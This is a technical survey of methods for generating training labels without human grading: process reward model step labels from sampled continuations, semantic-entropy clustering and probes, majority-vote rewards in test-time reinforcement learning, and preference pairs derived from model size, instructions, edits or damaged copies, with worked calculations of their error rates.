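Labellers marked each solution step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. A neutral step was correct but made no progress, and a negative one was incorrect or unreasonable, so the marks cover more than correctness. The labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to steer them towards one method. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 test problems.

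For most of the PRM800K project, the researchers showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current evaluator, so each contained an error that the evaluator had missed. In their simulations, choosing solutions this way worked as well as using about 2.6 times as much data. But only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, so the dataset has few examples of right answers from wrong reasoning. Labellers who could see that the answer was wrong knew there was a mistake to find, which may have made them harsher on ambiguous steps. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

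The resulting evaluator still did well on recent science and maths exams. Using it to pick the best of 100 solutions gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome evaluator and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two evaluators had different training data, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference.

### Sampling continuations

Human marks are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a procedure that needs only the final answer:

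1. Sample a solution to a problem with a known answer and split it into steps.
2. Give a language model the problem and the solution up to step *t*, and have it finish the solution *N* times.
3. Compare each of the *N* final answers with the key.
4. Label step *t* good if any of them is right (a hard label), or use the share that are right (a soft label).
5. Repeat for every step, then train an evaluator on the labels with cross-entropy.

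Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80. It writes "10% of 80 is 8", then "5% of 80 is 5", though the correct value is 4. Most continuations from there will add 8 and 5 and get 13, but one might start again, multiply 80 by 0.15 and get 12. If even one of eight continuations reaches 12, the false step gets a hard label of "good".

Sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced this number with a binary search for the first error. The search samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them succeeds, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. A ten-step solution then takes about four rounds of sampling instead of ten.

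Wang's team labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and compared their labels with the hard labels. The two sets agreed on 86% of steps when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four continuations per step. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate because more wrong steps passed as correct.

### Errors with eight continuations

If a single continuation succeeds with probability r, the chance that a step gets a hard label of "good" is

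P(marked good) = 1 − (1 − r)^N

as *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out. Take a correct step in a hard problem, from which the model reaches the right answer only 20% of the time, and a wrong step from which it recovers 10% of the time.

| Continuations | Correct step marked bad | Wrong step marked good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 41% | 34% |
| 8 | 17% | 57% |
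| 16 | 3% | 81% |

Suppose a continuation reaches the right answer 20% of the time from a correct step and 10% of the time from a wrong step. If a step is marked good when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, the correct step is marked bad 17% of the time (0.8⁸) and the wrong step is marked good 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Requiring two successes lowers the chance of marking the wrong step good to 19% but raises the chance of marking the correct step bad to 50%.

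A better sampler doesn't solve the problem either. If it succeeds 70% of the time from the correct step and 40% from the wrong one, the correct step is almost never labeled bad, but the wrong one is labeled good 98% of the time. Soft labels avoid the arbitrary cut-off, and with many continuations they approach the true success rates. But a wrong step in an easy problem might get 0.60 and a correct step in a hard problem 0.20.

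The label therefore measures the sampler's chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) draws the same conclusion and tests it with four open models on 3,400 human-marked solutions. The labels put the first error too early mostly on problems that the sampler rarely solved. A stronger Qwen model often put the error too late on problems it usually solved, apparently because it could repair the mistake. Wang and colleagues also found that a sampler produced much worse labels when its training data left out the problems being labeled, although this has no bearing on whether a step is correct.

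### The Qwen team's comparison

AI judges can also label steps by reading a solution and marking each step or naming the first wrong one. Zhang and colleagues compared all three label sources using evaluators built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested the evaluators on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. They also had each evaluator pick the best of eight solutions and counted how often the chosen solution's final answer was right.

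| Label source | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Eight continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Math-Shepherd's public labels | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Only the labels from the AI judge and those from the eight continuations cover the same solutions, so the 6.4-point difference in F1 between the evaluators trained on them best isolates the effect of the label source. The human labels in PRM800K are for different problems and solutions. People also labelled ProcessBench, so it may favour an evaluator trained on human labels.

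The detailed scores fit the calculation above. On grade-school problems, where continuations from a sound step usually succeed, the evaluator trained on continuations had the highest F1 (74.0). On OlympiadBench, a set of much harder problems, it accepted only 41% of fully correct solutions, compared with 97% for the judge-trained evaluator and 87% for the human-trained one.

Among the top three rows, the order on the best-of-8 test is the reverse of the order on ProcessBench. The differences are small, and none of these evaluators beat taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The best-of-8 test also counts only final answers, so it doesn't measure whether an evaluator notices bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The evaluator trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error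 in 3.8% of these solutions on average, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

The researchers also combined the two sources by keeping only solutions for which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet an evaluator trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They trained a final 7-billion-parameter evaluator on 1.5 million examples kept from an initial 3 million. It reached an F1 of 73.5, scored 67.6% on the best-of-8 test, and found 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Requiring agreement can't remove mistakes that both sources make, but a judge reading the step and a model trying to finish the solution probably make fairly different mistakes.

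The type of label also affects how to combine step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PSPO* that this lowers the score of longer solutions. With a probability of 0.95 per step, ten steps give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. Zhang and colleagues got better results with evaluators trained on continuations by using only the last step's score. That makes sense if each score already estimates the chance that the whole solution succeeds.

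### Training without step labels

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step of a solution "right" if the final answer is right and "wrong" if it is wrong. Many of these labels are false, so the evaluator can also put some of its probability in a "buffer" between right and wrong. During training, the buffer counts towards the correct prediction only some of the time, chosen at random, which stops the evaluator from putting all its probability there. The last step has no buffer and gets a larger weight.

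The method reached a ProcessBench F1 of 53.0 using Math-Shepherd's problems and solutions but not its step labels. Training on those step labels gave 28.9, and training on PRM800K gave 56.5. With 20% of the data, counting the buffer at random instead of every time raised F1 from 28.5 to 34.3, and the extra weight on the last step raised it to 49.1. However, F1 fell to 41.7 with 40% of the data and was 46.4 with 80%, so a difference of a few points between methods may mean little.

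FreePRM labels each step with the outcome of the whole solution, which amounts to using a single continuation, the one the model actually wrote. Averaged over many solutions, these labels give the model's chance of success from that step, which is also what sampled continuations estimate. The labels contain no new information about which steps are correct, so FreePRM's improvement over Math-Shepherd must come from how the evaluator handles them.

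Ding and colleagues instead correct for the sampler's ability. Near the first apparent error, they divide the success rate from a step by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, the correct step in the earlier example gets a label of 1 and the wrong one gets 0.5. They report that F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1. Sun and colleagues list the same 19.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when it is simply prompted to find errors, so the rise probably reflects all of the training, not just the correction.

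*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats a label as a count of successes, such as one in eight, because another eight continuations might give a different count. In the earlier example, one success in eight is nearly as likely after the correct step (34%) as after the wrong one (38%), while four successes are ten times as likely after the correct one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses samplers that correct their own mistakes, which makes wrong steps look good.

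### Recent checks of step labels

Audits outside pure maths give mixed results. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people reviewed 450 step labels from sampled continuations and corrected 46, or 10.2%. Reviewing existing labels instead of labelling from scratch may have led them to miss some errors.

*PRO-Step* (2026) used an AI judge to label the steps of a model that searches for documents before answering. The judge agreed with the researchers on 84% of steps in 50 examples. Kappa scores by type of step, apparently measured against a stronger language model, were 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning. Reasoning made up a tenth of the steps, so the overall figure is weak evidence of agreement on them. The judge had to decide whether a reasoning step added "new useful information", which is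 harder to define than a correct answer.

Proof checkers can label steps too. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of an ordinary written proof with a line of Lean code and marks the step wrong if the line fails. One solution correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the code referred to the library's version of that fact in a form the software didn't accept, so the step was labeled incorrect. The method also marks any step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of solutions in which the evaluator flagged an error too early by ProcessBench's standard rose from 158 to 379. The researchers suspect that this difference in convention is the main cause, but they haven't checked the early flags by hand.

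## Labels from clustering a model's own answers

Many questions have no answer key and no software that can check the answers. A developer can ask a model such a question several times and compute a label from how well its answers agree. This takes no human time, but it assumes that a model repeats itself when it has learned the relevant fact and varies its answer when it hasn't.

### From ten answers to a label

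For a maths problem, the developer extracts the final value from each answer and groups equal values. Free text needs a rule about meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to one question from the same model, changing only the random seed.
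2. Start a group with the first answer.
3. Compare each later answer with one member of each existing group. If a language model judges that the two entail each other, add the answer to that group. If no group fits, start a new one.
4. Compute a label from the sizes of the groups.

The entailment model takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.

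If the ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1, a developer can turn the sizes into labels in several ways.

| Label | Answers in the group of 7 | Answers in the group of 2 | Answer on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of samples | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k,

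H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

For these groups, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with different meanings give log 10, or 2.30, and ten with the same meaning give 0. Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that uses the probability the model assigned to each answer, but counting answers works about as well.

The first two labels apply to individual answers, while entropy applies to the question. An evaluator trained on entropy can therefore flag questions on which a model is unreliable, but it can't pick the best of the ten answers.

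A model may have learned the common misconception that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the Moon. If it gives that explanation in all ten samples, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers, and a majority vote labels all ten correct. These labels measure the model's consistency, which matches correctness only when errors vary from one sample to the next.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only that entropy can catch arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. They don't expect entropy to catch an error that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

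Arbitrary errors seem to have been common in the tested versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Across 30 combinations of model and task, entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a classifier trained on correctness labels. The classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

### Probes trained on entropy or on correctness

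Sampling ten answers to every question to measure entropy takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe, which takes little compute, to predict entropy from a single answer. The probe is a logistic regression on the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

The researchers had a model answer each training question once and saved its hidden state at the end of the answer. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the entropy and labelled it "high" or "low". For comparison, they trained accuracy probes on labels that recorded whether the first answer was correct. They used training sets of the same size for both kinds of probe and tested both on telling wrong answers from right ones.

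When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the two probes did about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy-trained probe's AUROC ranged from 2.0 points below the accuracy probe's to 2.8 points above it. The researchers then trained each probe on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the other three.

| Model | Advantage of entropy-trained probes on new datasets, in AUROC points |
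|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, two answer lengths | 7.9 ± 3.0 and 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so hidden states reveal it more easily than correctness, which depends on outside facts and noisy labels. In support, they found that entropy was easier than correctness to predict from hidden states. The second is that accuracy probes learn dataset-specific shortcuts, such as recognising a subject on which the model usually does well.

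The second explanation fits the results better. If entropy labels were better mainly because they are easier to learn, entropy-trained probes should have had a clear advantage on familiar datasets too, but they didn't. A shortcut would help an accuracy-trained probe on its own dataset and fail elsewhere, which is the pattern the researchers found. They didn't test either explanation directly.

Entropy labels can also create shortcuts. A yes–no question has only two possible answers, so its entropy can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, even if the model is guessing. With any threshold above that, every yes–no question gets the label "low entropy". One of the four datasets, BioASQ, contains many such questions. Kossen and colleagues suspect this is why their probe predicted entropy so well there for Llama-2-7B, even from the network's early layers.

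Another experiment suggests that the probe learned more than question types. Giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer lowered average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. It also lowered the probe's predictions, although the probe's training data included no such passages.

Two details of the comparison may have affected the size of the advantage. The researchers chose the network layers for each kind of probe by its results on familiar data, and those layers may not be the best ones for new data. However, for Llama-2-7B the entropy-trained probe did better on new datasets across most layers. For short answers, the correctness labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, a rough measure that may have disadvantaged the accuracy probes. Computing entropy from ten samples still worked better than either probe.

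### Later tests of the probes

Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a smaller study, *Shed-Hd*. They trained both kinds of probe on Llama-3.2-1B as baselines for their own detector. The scores are macro-F1.

| Test data | Method | BioASQ | TriviaQA | Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Accuracy probe | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.698 |
| | Entropy-trained probe | 0.605 | 0.645 | 0.656 |
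| New | Accuracy probe | 0.542 | 0.655 | 0.646 |
| | Entropy-trained probe | 0.519 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| Either | Entropy from ten samples, no probe | 0.607 | 0.732 | 0.684 |

The accuracy probe did better on all three datasets in both settings. But entropy from ten samples beat the accuracy probe on every new dataset. So the cluster-derived label carried useful information about correctness, but the probe trained on it failed to capture much of that information.

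Several differences could explain the conflict with Kossen's results. Vathul and colleagues used a much smaller model, probed only its last layer, and generated three answers per training question instead of ten. If their entropy labels came from those three answers, each label could take only three values (0, 0.64 or 1.10 nats). Macro-F1, unlike AUROC, also depends on a cut-off, and the best cut-off for detecting high entropy may not be the best for detecting wrong answers. The study gives reason to doubt that the advantage holds for every model and setup, but it isn't a close replication.

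Anyone comparing later results has to check which labels each probe was trained on. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods of detecting false answers on 17 datasets, using correctness labels from GPT-4o-mini. A probe trained on those labels is an accuracy probe in Kossen's sense, even if it is called a "semantic entropy probe", so its results can't show whether probes trained on entropy labels transfer better to new data.

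*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses entropy-trained probes in a detector for systems that look up documents before answering, and reports accuracy gains of 3–10% over an earlier detector. The earlier detector had no such probes, so the comparison doesn't show which labels train a better probe either.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Cluster labels can also serve directly as rewards, without a learned evaluator. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 answers to a problem, take the most common final answer as the label, and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. They train on each test set's questions without using the answer key.

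| Accuracy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 35.6% | 46.7% | 29.1% |
| After training on majority votes | 40.2% | 68.1% | 83.4% | 27.7% |

The gains are large in the first three columns, which are maths tests. After training, a single answer from the model was more accurate on average than a majority vote among 64 of its answers had been before. On MATH-500, the model was almost as accurate as one trained on the true answers. Training on one test also improved accuracy on the others, so the model was not simply memorising its own votes. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell slightly.

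Part of the gain may come from learning to stop and state an answer in a readable form, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so something other than difficulty must have held it back on the easy ones. Its answers to those easy problems averaged over 2,300 tokens before training and 624 afterwards. This can't explain the whole gain, since a model with extensive earlier training in reasoning also improved, from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

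Zuo and colleagues try to explain how training could work on AIME, where the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start. They found that 92% of individual rewards were still correct, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the majority answer and received the correct reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit".

A high share of correct rewards doesn't ensure that the model learns the right answer. Suppose 10 of 64 answers share the same wrong value, 4 are correct, and the other 50 are all wrong in different ways. The 50 scattered answers correctly get 0, so 78% of the rewards are right. But the ten answers that get 1 are wrong, and the four correct answers get 0, so training on this problem teaches the model the wrong answer. The improvement therefore has to come from problems where the majority is right, and from whatever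 the model learns on them that carries over to other problems.

The method also needs answers that are easy to match. *Learning on the Job* (2025) points out that it suits maths and multiple-choice questions but not coding tasks, where two correct programs can look entirely different.

### Collapse onto one answer

A majority vote discards the sizes of the smaller groups of matching answers, which *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, instead set each answer's reward to the share of samples that match it. They sample seven answers per problem. Answers in groups of 4, 2 and 1 earn 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, so less common answers still get some reward.

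The grading changes less than one might expect, because the training method compares each reward with the average for the problem. The largest group's reward is 0.14 above the average of 0.43, and the other two groups' rewards are 0.14 and 0.29 below it, so training still makes the most common answer more likely. A model gets the highest possible reward by always giving the same answer, whether or not it is right.

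When Joarder and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward alone, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reached 75.0% at step 60. Between steps 120 and 140, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 0.0%. The model was writing longer and more varied text, but its final answers had converged on one dominant group. Long training alone doesn't explain the collapse, because a run that used the true answers as the reward kept 97.7% of its peak accuracy to step 340.

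Joarder and colleagues delayed the collapse by adding a second reward for confident word choices. Accuracy held until about step 240, then fell to 1.1%. When they also penalized the small share of tokens that most reduced variety, the model still had 88.9% of its peak accuracy at step 340. They ran each experiment only once, so accuracy may collapse at different steps in a repeat run. Neither addition checks whether an answer is right, so a consistent error still earns a high reward.

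The number of possible answers seems to matter too. The run with two rewards and no penalty collapsed on problems with free-form answers but kept 64% of its peak accuracy on a test with ten options per question.

A developer can't detect this kind of collapse from the reward, which stays high. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks the leading answer's share of the votes on each problem and how often the leading answer has changed in recent steps. These can show that a vote is becoming fixed, but not whether it is fixed on the right answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and adds a check by an external tool. The tool helps because its evidence doesn't come from the model's own votes.

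### Choices that change the labels

A strict similarity rule can separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples said 1998 and others 1 October 1998. All were right, but a year doesn't entail a date, so the procedure split them and flagged the question as a likely confabulation. If six answers gave the date and four gave the year, the entropy would be 0.67 nats, compared with 0 if all ten were grouped together.

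A poor grouping model does more damage when the label is a reward. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) rewards each answer according to the size of its group. When DeBERTa, a small language model, grouped answers by meaning, the groups were poor and the policy often learned to earn reward without improving its answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers worked much better. For maths, simple text matching was enough.

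**Number of samples.** With ten samples, an answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never appearing (0.9¹⁰), so a question that the model answers inconsistently can still get an entropy of 0. More samples reduce this error but take more compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the groups that the samples missed and matches the usual method's performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

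More samples don't always make a majority label more accurate. The table gives the approximate chance that the correct answer gets more votes than the most likely wrong answer, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the rival 30% | Model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the rival 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 64 | 83% | 17% |
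| 256 | 97% | 3% |

Extra samples remove random label error when the correct answer is the most common one, but they make the wrong label nearly certain when a wrong answer is the most common. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the random error, which differs from prompt to prompt.

**Temperature** controls how random the samples are. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, halving the temperature changes these to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35 nats, although the model is the same. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models likewise gave more false answers with high certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

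Farquhar and colleagues report that their method isn't very sensitive to the details of sampling. This can be true even though a lower temperature reduces entropy on most questions, because the ranking of questions by entropy, and so the AUROC, can stay nearly the same. Labels based on a fixed entropy cut-off would still change.

Kossen and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each set of training questions, choosing the value that best divides the entropies into two compact groups. This value is halfway between the groups' averages. If the averages are 0.1 and 1.2 on an easy dataset, the cut-off is 0.65, and a question with an entropy of 0.80 counts as "high". On a harder dataset with averages of 0.6 and 2.0, the cut-off is 1.3, and the same question counts as "low". A developer who combines labels from several datasets should therefore use a common cut-off or keep the raw entropies. Kossen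 and colleagues found that splitting the questions into equal halves worked nearly as well as the chosen cut-off, and that soft labels brought no improvement in early tests.

Labels made by clustering one model's answers may not suit another model. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that training models to vary their answers more changed their accuracy little overall. The entropy of a model's answers to a question can therefore change even if the model is right just as often. A developer who keeps training a model should recompute its cluster labels from time to time.

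### Longer and open-ended answers

Two paragraphs rarely entail each other, even if both are accurate, because each includes details the other leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers and the original claim combined. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

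*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead samples 25 new versions of the whole text and sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. With only three groups, the entropy can't exceed 1.10 nats. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 versions support the claim or all contradict it, so a developer also has to check which group the versions fall into.

Splitting a text into claims doesn't help with a poem or a wedding speech, where quality depends on more than facts. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) instead measures agreement between open-ended answers by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and grouping answers whose embeddings are close.

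Few studies seem to compare cluster-based labels with human grades of quality. The closest evidence is about similarity. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) compared embedding clusters with the way people grouped the same statements. The embedding models that best matched people's associations were not the ones that scored highest on the Danish part of a standard benchmark, though the two rankings correlated at 0.62. A developer therefore can't assume that a generally good embedding model will group texts as people would.

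Even if the clusters matched people's groupings perfectly, the largest one might not contain the best texts. If eight of ten wedding speeches open with the same joke, they may form the largest cluster, while the most original speech is in a cluster by itself and gets the lowest score. To find out how often this happens, researchers could have people grade all the samples for each prompt without seeing the clusters, then check whether texts from larger clusters get higher grades.

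## Labels assigned from how an output was produced

A developer can label outputs without anyone reading them if the way they were produced suggests how good they are. For example, a large model usually answers better than a small one, so the developer can generate an answer from each and record the large model's as preferred. This requires only the computing needed to generate the answers. Some of the labels are wrong because they depend only on which model wrote the answer, and the small model's answer is sometimes better.

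| Preferred | Rejected | Assumption | What could separate them apart from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's answer | Smaller model's answer | Larger models answer better | Each model's usual length, wording and layout |
| Answer to a good instruction | Answer to a bad instruction | The instruction changes the target quality and little else | Stock openings, refusals, length |
| Edited text | Its draft | The editor improves the text | Signs of AI writing that the editor removes |
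| Original | Damaged copy | The damage only makes the text worse | Traces of the damage, such as a gap or a change of style |

### Larger and smaller models

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, ranked answers by which of five versions of Meta's LLaMA produced them. The top-ranked version had 30 billion parameters and a prompt with three carefully written example conversations, while the bottom one had 7 billion parameters and one example from a standard set. They trained an evaluator on pairs ranked this way and tested it on human choices from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH.

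| Evaluator or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 59.4% |
| Trained on 25,057 pairs from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site | 63.7% |
| Trained on 13,687 pairs ranked by model and prompt | 65.2% |
| The same method without the filter for length and wording | 55.5% |
| Trained on 11,738 human labels | 65.2% |
| Trained on 43,835 human labels | 71.8% |

Labels from ranking answers by model and prompt worked as well as a similar number of human labels, but only after two filters were applied. The first removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose preferred answer was suspiciously short. The second kept only pairs on which an evaluator trained on StackExchange agreed with the ranking. Without the first filter, an evaluator trained on the ranking did worse than always picking the longer answer.

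Size also mattered less than the prompt. GPT-4 compared each version with another model, Alpaca-7B, in 160 trials. The 7-billion-parameter model with the careful examples won 52, while the 30-billion-parameter model with standard examples won 39. The small model won 12 trials with one standard example and 12 with three, so labels that ranked its three-example outputs above its one-example outputs were probably close to random.

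Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested model size as a source of labels on newer models. They labeled every answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than the one it was paired with from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the public Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had picked the best answers from much stronger models, gave 63.0. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for those pairs gave 62.9.

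Many of these benchmarks have checkable answers, so the policy learned more than style. However, preferring a larger model's answers didn't always help. Training the policy to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from one with 32 or 14 billion parameters made the policy worse.

Geng and colleagues also trained a small model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Training on a small difference between sources can therefore push a policy far beyond anything in the data. If larger models simply use more headings, the policy may also learn to use more.

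### Good and bad instructions

A developer can keep the model fixed and change its instructions. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a model continue each conversation twice, once with a note asking for a harmless response and once with a note asking for a harmful one. They labelled the first response as preferred. They worded the two notes as similarly as possible so that the responses would differ mainly in harmfulness.

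For comparison, they had the same model judge two answers to an ordinary prompt. They trained a preference model on each set of labels and tested both on 2,000 human comparisons.

| Model used to make the data | Source of the label | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | AI judge | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | Instruction | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | AI judge | 45.7% | 66.2% |
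| LLaMA-30B | Instruction | 55.9% | 66.7% |

The instruction labels worked better in all four comparisons, but on harmlessness they were only a little better than guessing. In one of the published pairs, the good response opens with "That's a bad idea" and the bad one with "By all means". An evaluator can tell these apart by their openings, but that method won't work when two answers open alike and only one contains dangerous advice. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) warns that pairs with large differences may teach simple features that don't generalize. Length can be another clue, as in the legal documents that Claude wrote at three prompted levels of quality.

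The advantage of instruction labels shrank as the model became a better judge. Yang and colleagues had the model relabel the same pairs by judging them, then trained a policy on each set of labels. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on instruction labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons and 89% of comparisons of story outlines. With LLaMA-30B, the figures were 55% and 36%. Current models judge much better than either, so instruction labels probably have less of an advantage now.

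### Edited texts and their drafts

An edit is stronger evidence of quality than a model's size, because someone has at least read the draft. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained evaluators on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs edited by professional writers. Some evaluators were trained only to prefer the edited version, while others were also trained on quality scores for each version. The researchers tested the evaluators on five sets of writing comparisons. On the same sets, they tested Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, by treating the text that looked less like AI writing as its choice.

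| Test set | Texts compared | Edits only | Edits and scores | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | 99.5% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and AI, or two AI | 54.2% | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 71.2% | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Two human | 67.0% | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Two AI | 46.8% | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | | 67.7% | 74.3% | 65.0% |

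The detector wasn't built to judge quality, but its average was close to that of the evaluator trained only on edits. The best evaluator's 74.3% average therefore overstates how well it judges writing. Its average falls to 67.9% without Synthetic Mirror, which the detector solved perfectly.

Style Mimic is more informative because both texts in each pair are by people. The two edit-trained evaluators in the table chose the better text about two-thirds of the time, so they had learned something besides how to spot AI writing. But a Llama model trained on the same edits scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror and only 43% on Style Mimic, so the edits alone evidently don't determine whether an evaluator learns more than how to spot AI writing.

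Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the best evaluator on AI text alone. They generated up to 20 AI edits of each draft and had nine professional writers rank three versions. The edit the evaluator scored highest had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for a random edit and 2.26 for the draft. AI wrote all three versions, so detecting human authorship can't explain this result.

Results from a later version of the evaluator are harder to interpret because every paragraph added to its training data had a human author and a high score. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 by writing students, all scored 7.5. The retrained evaluator gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and various language models between 4.8 and 6.6. The researchers see this as evidence that the evaluator generalises, but it may just have learned to score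 human writing higher.

### Damaged copies

A developer can also make the rejected answer by damaging a good one. For instance, the developer could replace one sentence in the correct explanation of the Moon's phases with the false claim about the Earth's shadow. Geng and colleagues suggest this kind of targeted damage as future work but don't test it.

When a developer replaces a true sentence in one copy of an output with a false one and labels the other copy as better, the label is reliable if the new sentence is actually false and nothing else changed. But a false sentence written by a language model may differ in style from the rest of the text, and deleting a sentence instead makes the damaged copy shorter. A harmless edit to the preferred copy, such as using the same language model to replace a true sentence with another true one, would leave similar traces in both copies.

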